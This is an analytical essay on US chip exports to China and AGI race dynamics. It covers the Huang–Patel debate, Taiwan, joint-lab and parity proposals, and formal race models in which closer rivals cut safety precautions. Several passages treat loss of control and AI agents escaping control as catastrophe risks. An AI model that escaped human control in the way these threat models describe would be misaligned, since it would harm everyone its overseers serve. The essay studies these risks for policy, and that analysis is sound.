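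Patel was not persuaded. Tesla sold excellent cars in China and Apple sold excellent phones, but Chinese competitors came to dominate both markets anyway. Anthropic already runs its models on three different kinds of chip. Huang replied that people can change cars easily but seldom abandon a computing platform, because switching takes so much work. He's probably right about ordinary companies. But the few laboratories that might build AGI can do that work, so software ties are weakest for the customers who matter most to the race.

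Huang also insisted that China already had enough compute for the dangerous uses Patel feared, and that Huawei would replace any Nvidia chips China couldn't buy. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang treats American sales as making no difference to China's compute and yet deciding whether China stays on CUDA. Those claims could both be true if Huawei could make enough chips to fully replace Nvidia's. But Huang said Nvidia's chips were better, and when pressed he accepted that sales would send China compute, adding "So what?" To defend his argument, Huang would have to admit that sales help Chinese AI now and claim that the later benefits are worth it.

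A chip must outperform Huawei's to take customers from it, but the better the chip is, the more it helps Chinese laboratories. In late 2025 the White House blocked the B30A, a cut-down version of a newer Nvidia chip. One think tank rated the B30A at more than twice the power of Huawei's best chip. A month later Trump approved the H200, which by Patel's figures is two to three times as good as Huawei's 910C.

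### A buyer who doesn't want to depend

The argument also depends on China being willing to buy the chips. Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* reports that four days after Trump announced the H200 decision, Sacks said China was "rejecting our chips" because it wanted "semiconductor independence". Beijing has since let in only limited numbers, and in November 2026 Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments without giving a reason, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports.

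If Beijing understands the American plan, it can avoid becoming dependent by importing only enough chips to help its best laboratories and reserving most domestic demand for Huawei. Brookings notes that Beijing attached conditions to its import approvals to promote self-reliance, which suggests that it is trying to do this. Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* says that few people expect American technology to become China's standard, but that even the worst outcome, in which the sales help China without making anyone dependent on Nvidia, would not be catastrophic.

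The original ban may still have helped Huawei, and the sales may have come too late. If Chinese companies had been able to buy Nvidia chips without interruption, they might never have invested seriously in an alternative. But Washington had cut them off in 2022, and they could expect it to happen again.

### What sales would do to the race

Huang told Patel that the United States should win at all five of what he considers the AI industry's layers, from energy and chips up to applications. This is a contest for markets and long-run power with no end point, unlike a race to AGI. Selling chips affects the three kinds of shorter race differently.

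Selling chips to China should narrow the gap between American and Chinese models at first, because Chinese developers would have more compute. The gap might widen again later if the sales had slowed Huawei's growth and Washington then stopped them. A policy meant to preserve American dominance could look like a failure for years by the measure American officials cite most often, which is how many months American models are ahead of Chinese ones.

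The effect on the date of the first AGI is less clear. Faster Chinese progress would bring that date forward only if a Chinese company overtook the American leader or prompted it to speed up. Nvidia could also spend its Chinese profits on better chips for American laboratories, which would bring AGI forward directly, but with 8% of its revenue at stake, this effect is probably small. If AGI is far enough away for Chinese chipmaking to matter, a weaker Huawei could delay a Chinese AGI without delaying an American one.

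Selling chips to China doesn't by itself end the rivalry sooner. Triolo comes closest to explaining how it could. He argues that export controls have blocked an international safety regime, and proposes talks in which the United States might relax restrictions on hardware for running trained models to build trust. In that plan, the sales are a concession, which only has value if Washington can withhold it. Huang also wanted dialogue with Chinese researchers about misuse, but he didn't make sales depend on it.

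### Why the date of AGI matters

Suppose export controls hold back Chinese AI for five years, after which Chinese factories make enough good chips. If AGI arrives within those five years, the controls will have worked when it mattered most. If AGI takes twenty years, the controls will have given the United States an early advantage that has long since disappeared, and American companies will have lost their largest foreign market.

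| | Sell chips | Withhold chips |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI within about five years** | Chinese developers have more compute in the decisive years. A weaker Huawei comes too late to help the United States. | Chinese developers are short of compute in the decisive years. Their chip industry has too little time to replace imports. |
| **AGI in about twenty years** | Chinese models improve sooner. American firms keep more of the market, and China may take longer to supply itself. | Chinese models fall behind for some years and then recover on Chinese chips. American firms have lost customers and Washington has lost leverage. |

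A Brookings article uses this logic to defend the H200 decision. In 2022 and 2023, it says, superintelligence seemed a few years away and seemed to require chips that only the United States had. A blockade might have made sense then, because a short delay for China could have brought a permanent American advantage. By February 2026, according to the article, scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", models had become hard to tell apart, and future gains would come from useful applications. Under those conditions, strict controls would mainly give the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers.

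The premise has not held up. Epoch AI's index shows no plateau in early 2026 or afterwards. Two months after the article appeared, Huang and Patel were arguing about Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding unknown software flaws that the company first gave it to selected American firms so they could repair their systems. By September, Amodei thought AI had begun to speed up its own development. Fast progress doesn't prove that AGI will arrive within five years, but anyone who accepts the Brookings reasoning should now be less confident in its conclusion.

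Late AGI wouldn't settle whether to sell China chips either. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman also ask whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough and whether China is racing for the frontier, in a Foreign Affairs essay reprinted as Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, they would tighten controls as far as they can be enforced. If AI levels off but copying stays hard, they still find controls valuable for slowing China. If copying is easy, controls lose most of their value and may even backfire if they hinder the spread of American systems abroad. The Brookings article's argument therefore also depends on copying being easy, and it cites capable Chinese models such as DeepSeek's as evidence.

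Triolo reports that some supporters of controls now admit the clear advantage could take a decade to appear, by which time AGI would probably be close and China's chip industry far stronger. In 2025 he judged that both countries already had enough compute for at least two more generations of models. Controls do take effect with a delay, because chips bought earlier keep running. But by 2026 leading Chinese laboratories were naming compute as a chief constraint, which suggests that the controls are already limiting Chinese AI development, well before a decade has passed.

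The table also doesn't show the case that best supports the dependence argument. Suppose a ban would make China self-sufficient in 2032, while sales would delay this until 2037 (both dates are invented). Dependence would then help the United States in the race only if AGI arrived between those dates, when Washington could still cut China off if it had kept selling, but not if it had imposed a ban. If AGI arrives in 2029, the ban is better for an American lead. If it arrives in 2046, China makes its own chips under either policy. Outside the 2032 to 2037 window, selling may be good for American business but do little for the American position when AGI arrives.

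Nobody knows how long that period would be. If Beijing keeps subsidizing Huawei whatever Washington does, sales might delay self-sufficiency by a year or less. Patel raised this problem with Huang, calling the next few years critical. Huang replied that, if so, all the world's models should run on American technology during those years, but he conceded that this would not guarantee protection against Chinese cyberattacks.

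### Whether Washington could stop selling in time

Cutting off chip sales works only while China still needs American chips, and a careful buyer will try to end that need before the cut-off comes. Supporters of sales can answer that a ban today has the same limit. Selling chips now saves the leverage for later, which makes sense if sales slow the development of Chinese substitutes and a later cut-off would do more good than one today. If China will replace American chips on much the same schedule anyway, Washington should use its leverage while it still has it.

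A later cut-off wouldn't affect chips already sold, and buyers who expected it could stockpile more. American officials would have to recognize that AGI was near and act quickly, against the wishes of companies that by then earned a great deal in China. Their record in 2025 isn't encouraging. Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and allowed them again in July. Chinese buyers learned that American supply was unreliable, and Washington gained no lasting restriction.

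One way to make the leverage last longer is to rent out compute instead of selling chips. *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*, by Schneider, the chip analyst Dylan Patel, and Nanos, describes renting as a way to earn money from Chinese companies while keeping a kill switch. The November 2026 rule on remote access closed off much of this option. According to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* in The Indian Express, Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", so at least some of the dependence was real.

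The other option is to withhold chipmaking machines. In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, Thompson proposes letting China buy the best Nvidia chips while closing the loopholes through which Chinese factories get Western equipment. Chinese companies could then buy good chips but would probably be unable to copy them. He accepts that China might develop its own machines in response. Still, this is the only version of the argument that clearly answers the objection, but it requires tighter controls on machines than the United States has managed so far.

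### Taiwan

Thompson wants to sell chips to China mainly to prevent a war. American AI companies depend almost completely on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips and those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. A Chinese invasion would probably destroy its factories. Thompson argues that China has a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs those factories, and that each American restriction since 2018 has weakened that reason. He would therefore let even Huawei order its chips from TSMC, although he concedes that this "does, without question, unleash China in terms of AI".

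*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, a newsletter article, drew a similar conclusion when Beijing told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. It warns that China is becoming less vulnerable to a disruption in Taiwan while the United States remains exposed. Thompson and Triolo add that a ban on selling chips to China might lead it to attack Taiwan sooner. China's military position has improved over time in most respects, so Beijing could wait. If it came to believe that American companies were close to a decisive form of AI, built on Taiwanese chips it couldn't buy, it would see waiting as dangerous.

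One reply is that China still depended on Taiwan after years of controls. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) told the Commerce Secretary that, on the available evidence, Huawei's flagship 910C chip had been made in Taiwan and South Korea, not in China. This only partly answers the argument, because Washington had barred Huawei from TSMC in 2020 and Beijing could hardly count on that supply. AI chips are also a small part of the losses a war would cause. Taiwan makes huge numbers of simpler chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines, and its economy and China's are deeply connected, as Thompson himself points out. Beijing's claim to the island is much older than the AI industry, and access to chips is unlikely to decide whether Beijing goes to war.

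The argument seems right about the direction of the effect, but nobody has shown how large the effect is. The argument also conflicts with the plan to sell now and cut China off later. If access to Taiwanese chips helps keep the peace, a cut-off just before AGI would remove that protection when Beijing had most reason to fear falling behind. Washington can use chip sales to reassure China or threaten to withhold them, but doing either makes the other less credible.

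## The case for parity as a reason for both sides to stop

Both supporters and opponents of selling chips to China want the United States to stay ahead. Some critics of racing think that evenly matched rivals would have better reasons to stop than a leader and a follower would. If they are right, American help for Chinese AI might shorten the race by narrowing the gap, which could end the rivalry sooner.

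*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) gives the clearest version of the argument. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, wrote it in March 2025, when many Americans had concluded from DeepSeek's R1 model that the United States must race harder. They doubted that China had caught up, since OpenAI had already announced a stronger model than the one R1 matched. But they argued that if China had caught up, both countries should race less.

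### Why level rivals might prefer to stop

Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with her opponent at mile zero, should probably run. If both start at mile zero and can agree to cancel the race, they should cancel it, because both would then survive, though neither would get the money. The argument depends on the option to cancel, without which Goldstein and Salib say a runner at the starting line should "run like mad".

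The country that won the race would gain economic and military dominance, and the loser would live under that dominance. As the rivals draw level, the leader's chance of winning falls, so racing is worth less to it on average. The outcome also becomes less certain, which makes racing even less attractive to a risk-averse state, one that prefers a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average result.

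Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two countries have 100 units of power and wealth between them. The winner takes all 100, the loser keeps nothing, and if they stop, each keeps 50. Economists often represent risk aversion by valuing an outcome at the square root of its size, which makes the first units matter more than the last. Winning is then worth 10, losing 0 and stopping about 7.1.

| Leader's chance of winning | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to its rival | Value of stopping, to each |
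|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 7.1 |

A leader with a 90% chance of winning prefers to race, although its rival would gladly stop. The leader starts to prefer stopping when its chance falls to about 71%, and at 50% both sides prefer to stop. A state that didn't mind risk and valued each unit equally would keep racing at any chance above 50%.

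Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that AI has no finish line and that a bigger lead may bring bigger rewards. They therefore consider a race with "momentum", in which each further step ahead is worth more than the last. In their example, a country whose AI is 5% better might capture an extra 5% of world output, while one whose AI is 10% better might get a 20% boost. This could happen if AI sped up economic growth and the leading country reinvested the proceeds in better AI. A country that was already ahead would then have good reason to keep investing. Two evenly matched rivals would gain least from further investment, because a small advantage is worth little and the other side can cancel it by spending as much.

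The claim about momentum is less convincing than the one about risk. A government that thought only about its next step would see little point in investing at a tie, but one that planned years ahead would see that the first step makes later ones more valuable. Momentum also makes a tie unstable, since one lucky breakthrough could put a country where it gains most from pressing on. Some formal models of races find that rivals try hardest when they are close.

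### A laboratory that both countries own

A month later, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, described how the two countries could stop racing without giving up AI. They reject disarmament because a country that gave up frontier AI would lose new medicines and economic growth along with the weapons, whereas giving up missiles frees money for schools and hospitals. Sharing models looks more promising because they cost almost nothing to copy. If the leader always handed over its best model, the other country would catch up at once and neither would have a decisive advantage. But a government could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

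Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory that would build the best models in the world. It would merge a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, under one chief executive from each country. The two governments would split control and tax revenue equally, and would put their AI investments into the laboratory until it had more compute than anyone else. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, so the most powerful systems would reach both countries at once.

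The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models, roughly equally. A country gains little from owning the best model if its rival can run 10,000 times as many copies.

Secret development would then matter much less. A government could still train a model in secret, but it would gain no advantage unless that model was better than the laboratory's. Inspectors would only have to make sure that nobody was building a better model, not examine every model in both countries. Goldstein and Salib think this is feasible because the best models need huge data centres, which are hard to hide. They cite New START as a precedent. Under that treaty, the United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons and checked each other's compliance, though Goldstein and Salib admit that the checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

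This guarantee lasts only while the joint laboratory stays ahead of everyone else. Goldstein and Salib expect it to be more careful than competing laboratories, since neither country would fear falling behind. But if it held back a model for six months of safety work, a private company might overtake it, and the company's home country would have the better model. The governments could prevent that by limiting private developers' compute, a drastic step in either country. The laboratory might end the rivalry sooner, but by pooling the best researchers and the most chips, it could also make AGI arrive sooner.

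The equal split of compute would also require very large-scale American support. If the tenfold American advantage that Astral Codex Ten counted in 2025 also held for inference compute, the United States would have 10 of every 11 units, and an equal split would give 4.5 of those to China.

### How a large lead could provoke an attack

Goldstein and Salib, like Rendall and colleagues, worry that a state facing permanent domination might attack before its rival wins, a possibility the footrace analogy leaves out. That risk would make a large American lead itself a danger.

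In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue from the assumptions of people who want to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If these assumptions hold, China would have to treat an American project as a threat to its existence, above all if superintelligence could prevent China from retaliating with nuclear weapons. A limited cyber or conventional attack on American data centres and chip factories might seem less risky to Beijing than waiting. Katzke and Futerman add that American advocates give China cause to worry. In 2024 Amodei wrote of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

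They argue that a country could race without this risk if its rival didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project or still expected to win. Ignorance of the stakes would contradict the assumption that motivates the race, and a project of this size would be nearly impossible to hide. That leaves a race close enough for the rival to hope to win. This supports parity as protection against war, but a rival that doesn't attack because it hopes to win will also keep racing.

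Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the threat of sabotage to restrain both sides. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that tried to dominate AI could expect its rivals to disable the project by hacking or, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. Goldstein and Salib say it is "hotly contested" whether anyone could do this without starting a full-scale war. If the threat did restrain both sides, it would weaken the case for helping China catch up, because a country doesn't need equally good models to attack a data centre.

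The danger of preventive war depends heavily on whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would need a complicated plan to work the first time, without ever testing it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, randomize its routines and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, China could fall far behind in AI and still deter an invasion, so it would have much less reason to attack. But either side could then also survive losing the race. This weakens Goldstein and Salib's case for a truce, in which racing at even odds is so unattractive because the loser risks being dominated.

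Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that states act on what they believe about AI, so fear of a disarming strike could lead to war even if such a strike were impossible. He lists several ways to prevent an attack, including protecting AI facilities, threatening retiliation and reassuring the rival, for example by sharing technology. Besides earning chip revenue, American support could therefore make waiting more attractive to Beijing than attacking.

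Parity could cause fears of its own. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries with equal systems might not agree that they are equal. Each could enter a confrontation expecting to win, or unaware that the other's hackers had already broken into its systems. Shifts in the balance of power have also long caused wars, and helping China close a six-month gap would be such a shift. It might frighten Washington as much as a growing American lead would frighten Beijing.

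Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the uncertain years before AGI are more dangerous than AGI itself, and suggests that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. But Miles Brundage expects speed to make companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. This matters for parity because a close race without openness would combine the uncertainty that worries Kreps with the corner-cutting that worries Brundage.

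### Why parity might not produce an agreement

Two evenly matched rivals have a reason to make an agreement, but each also has to believe that the other will keep it. Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it expects the other to race. They contrast this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think the race is a trust dilemma because even the winner risks war, loss of control and an extreme concentration of power at home. If they are right, governments that could check each other's compliance would have no reason to race.

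That assumes both governments see these dangers. President Trump has rejected calls to slow down. In China, Gao Wen, who sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. This leaves some room for common rules, but he doesn't seem to think the race as a whole needs stopping, and closing the gap wouldn't change his mind.

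The case for parity also depends on checking compliance, which may be too difficult. Katzke and Futerman believe inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because such a project would be distinct from the rest of the economy. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe come close to the opposite view. They argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military AI recognizable, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware.

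This disagreement is partly about what inspectors would be looking for. In 2026, the companies closest to AGI sell their models to ordinary customers and use the same expertise to build stronger ones. This looks more like the situation Vaynman and Volpe describe than a separate government project. Large data centres are still hard to hide, so inspectors might find it easier to enforce a limit on the size of training runs than a ban on particular uses of AI.

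Anthropic holds that talks go best when the United States has a large lead. The earlier example partly supports this, since unequal states can also agree to stop if they don't insist on equal terms. A state with a 10% chance of winning values the race at 1 unit, so it should accept any deal that gives it more than 1 of the 100 units. A leader with a 90% chance would want at least 81. Both would therefore gain from a deal that gave the leader 85 units and its rival 15.

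But the weaker state would have to trust a much stronger one to keep its word. A country with 85 units might well be able to break the treaty and take the rest, and a rival that foresaw this might prefer to keep racing. If the two countries were equal, each could punish the other for a violation. Perhaps the best argument for parity is that an agreement between equals might therefore last longer, even if a large lead made China more eager to sign one.

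Deliberately creating parity is much harder to defend than making the best of it once it exists. In the example, an American government with a 90% chance of winning would give up a race worth 9. If China agreed to stop, the United States would get a truce worth 7.1. If China took the chips and kept racing, the United States would have a race worth 5.

Washington might still want a truce if it feared that racing could cause a catastrophe for everyone. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the race ends in a loss of control that is as bad for both countries as losing the race, and that stopping removes this risk. Racing from a strong lead is then worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, which is less than the truce. The truce would be better at any risk above about 21%. But a government that believed the risk was this high would already want to stop and wouldn't need to strengthen China first. American support would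 help only if China refused to stop without it, but China has more to gain from a truce when it is behind.

China might well refuse a truce that kept it in second place, so the United States could offer technology as part of the deal. Washington could then provide it in stages, as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to the agreed limits. Rented compute would suit this better than chips because it is easier to withdraw, though for that reason Beijing might not consider it much of a concession.

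### How far the authors go

Goldstein and Salib come closest to asking for American support. The laboratory they propose would give China access to American researchers, money and compute, and they present it as very different from trying to keep chips out of China. But China would also contribute, and the two countries would share control. Their proposal is therefore an exchange, and it doesn't support selling chips to China in the hope that it slows down in return.

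Katzke and Futerman want both countries to refrain from building superintelligence. They write that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence, so their position is compatible with some export controls. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve AI safety, both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race. A government could accept all of this and still refuse to sell China any chips. The argument against racing is that the United States should stop trying to extend its lead, which is a weaker claim than that it should help China catch up.

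### The US-China dialogue in late 2026

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first formal US-China talks on AI risks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent hoped for a common understanding of the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which agree on the substance and set the next exchange for November.

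American models were about six months ahead at the time, so the two governments didn't need parity to start talking. But the subjects of their talks have been modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent added the testing of advanced models before release to them on 10 November. Countries can compare testing methods and report accidents without slowing AI development.

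Days later the Commerce Department announced its new limits on remote access. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November and called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The talks continued despite the tighter controls, which fits Anthropic's view that pressure and diplomacy can go together but doesn't show that pressure gets better terms.

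Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent was more specific, describing in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China.

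The military agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The agreement is a promise about who gives orders in war, so both countries could keep it while racing to AGI as fast as they can.

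UDN said the next round of the dialogue would be on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear in December. Bessent and He apparently did not hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the Shenzhen summit.

At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed that the two countries agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri wants them to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such requirements could delay some releases if the governments made them binding, so this proposal comes closer to slowing the race than anything the governments have announced. Trump and Xi may be able to discuss it at the G20 summit in Miami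 in December, where Reuters expected them to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

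## Whether a closer rival makes the leader go faster

Until the two countries agree to stop racing, American support for Chinese AI would make the race closer. If the leading laboratory speeds up when a rival draws near, chip sales could make the first AGI arrive sooner even if no Chinese company ever took the lead. Economists have studied this response since the 1980s, first in companies competing for a patent, and several have recently adapted their models to AI. The models give different results, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about the prizes and dangers.

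### What the leader gains from one more step

In a patent race, the first company to complete an invention gets the whole market. Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled such a race as a series of steps in which each company watches the other's progress. Both try harder as the gap between them closes. A company that falls far behind gives up, which lets the leader relax. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) call this the discouragement of laggards.

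A step matters most to both companies when they are close, as an invented example shows. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and a company has a 50% chance of winning it when the race is level, 80% when it is one step ahead and 95% when it is two steps ahead. Moving from level to one step ahead is worth 30, and moving from one step ahead to two is worth 15. For the follower, catching up from one step behind is worth 30, and moving from two steps behind to one is worth 15.

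The pattern is the opposite in Goldstein and Salib's race with momentum, where 5% better AI brings an extra 5% of world output and 10% better AI brings an extra 20%.

| Prize | Value of the first step ahead | Value of the second step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One winner takes 100 | 30 | 15 |
| Gains grow with the lead | 5 | 15 |

With a single prize, the leader's reward for another step shrinks as it pulls away. With momentum, the reward grows.

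Goldstein and Salib's footrace has a single prize, like a patent race. They use it to argue that evenly matched runners would want to cancel the race, which is a separate question from how fast they would run until then. Rivals for a single prize may most want to end the race when they are evenly matched, but they may also try hardest then, until the race ends. Parity would then be valuable if the rivals reached an agreement, but dangerous otherwise.

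It is unclear which kind of prize AGI offers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over AI research, after which any lead would keep growing. That resembles momentum. But they also expect the leader to win for good at some point, which is a single prize, and two rivals approaching that point side by side would have strong reason to hurry. If AI remains an ordinary business in which customers can change supplier, a small lead matters less, and so does how close a rival is.

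### How a smaller gap reduces safety

Models of patent races leave out the possibility of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added that possibility, and later models of AI races often build on its model.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the resulting expected payoffs as s for the winner and 1 − e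 times the winner's s for each loser.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities and the leader leads the second team by a gap, Δ. The leader's level of safety then follows in four steps.

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ.
2. If the second team stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s.
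3. It prefers to stay behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
4. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

This matches the published result. For example, if enmity is 0.5, the leader's capability is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.6, the gap is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but staying behind is also worth 0.2 to it (half of 0.4), so it has no reason to. If the follower's capability rises to 0.7, the gap falls to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader's speed, c − s, also rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Because its capability hasn't changed, all of the extra speed comes from dropping precautions.

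American support could also affect enmity. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology and merging into joint projects among the ways to build trust between rivals. In the example, support that halved the gap would leave the risk unchanged only if it also halved enmity, from 0.5 to 0.25. A joint laboratory might reduce enmity that much, but ordinary chip sales probably wouldn't, judging by Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports after Washington had approved the sales.

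Adding more teams to the race also increases the danger. When precautions matter more than capability, the average chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team can have. With μ at 0.4 and e at 0.5, the risk is 73% for two teams and 80% for three.

Teams' knowledge of each other's progress can also raise the risk. If the same two teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the risk would be 60% instead of 73%. Teams that can't see a close rival don't cut their precautions in response to it. American and Chinese developers publish test scores for almost every model, so they are closer to the riskier case, in which teams know each other's progress.

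The model is very simple. The teams choose only once, and each added unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. The model also has no dates, so it can't be used to estimate how many months sooner the leader would finish. But it gives a clear reason to expect that a closer rival would make the leader less careful.

### When the follower is the danger

The follower in that model influences the leader but never builds anything. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), either of two states can use a new technology before learning how to control its risks, and a disaster caused by either state harms both.

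Whether a close race is safer depends on how hostile the two states are and how capable the follower is. If they are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it catch up adds a danger. If hostility is high and the follower is nearly as capable as the leader, it will use the risky technology even while behind, because that gamble is its best chance of winning. Helping it catch up then reduces the shared risk, since a state that understands the technology better can compete without gambling as much.

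This makes partial support look risky. A follower with no hope of winning may stay out of the race, but a little help could make it a desperate contender. A follower that has drawn level may be more careful. Chinese developers are about six months behind, so they still have some hope of winning. In this model, the effect of more American chips would depend mostly on how bad an American victory would seem to the Chinese government.

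Sharing safety research may also backfire. If neither side is using the most dangerous version of a technology, making that version somewhat safer can lead them to start using it. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It doesn't arise when both sides already use the most dangerous version, because safety research then just reduces the danger.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside authority to enforce it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it prevents a race only for certain sizes of gap between the leader and the follower. This gives some support for offering technology as part of a bargain, but not for selling it unconditionally.

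### Adding another racer

American support could add a new contender to the race as well as bring a rival closer to the leader. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models what this would do during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to use for making models more capable. It always uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Two forces push the laboratories to go faster than they would if they decided together.

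The first is the contest for commercial leadership. Each month of head start improves a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 8%, so a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level.

The second is the shared hazard, the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every laboratory's stake. With three laboratories, each takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed creates, but keeps all of the benefit of reaching AGI earlier.

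Gan combines the two forces into a hurdle, the smallest reduction in the hazard for which a laboratory will accept a month of delay. Under a common rule for the whole industry, the hurdle would be 0.25%, because waiting for the profits costs that much each month. With three separate laboratories it is three times as high, 0.75%, since each counts a third of the hazard. The contest adds another 7.5 percentage points, which brings the hurdle to about 8.3%, high enough that a laboratory will refuse most delays.

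| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

If support for China added a fourth laboratory as strong as the other three, takeoff would be 3.4 months shorter and the chance of catastrophe six percentage points higher. This is the most direct estimate of an earlier arrival from any of these models, but it shouldn't be taken literally.

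The figures for three laboratories come from what Gan calls an illustrative scenario, so they are not findings. He takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he adjusts the importance of the contest until the three laboratories choose to spend half of their compute on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so coordination still helps, but much less. If takeoff would last less than about 13 months, the three laboratories would not choose the assumed 50%, however important the contest was.

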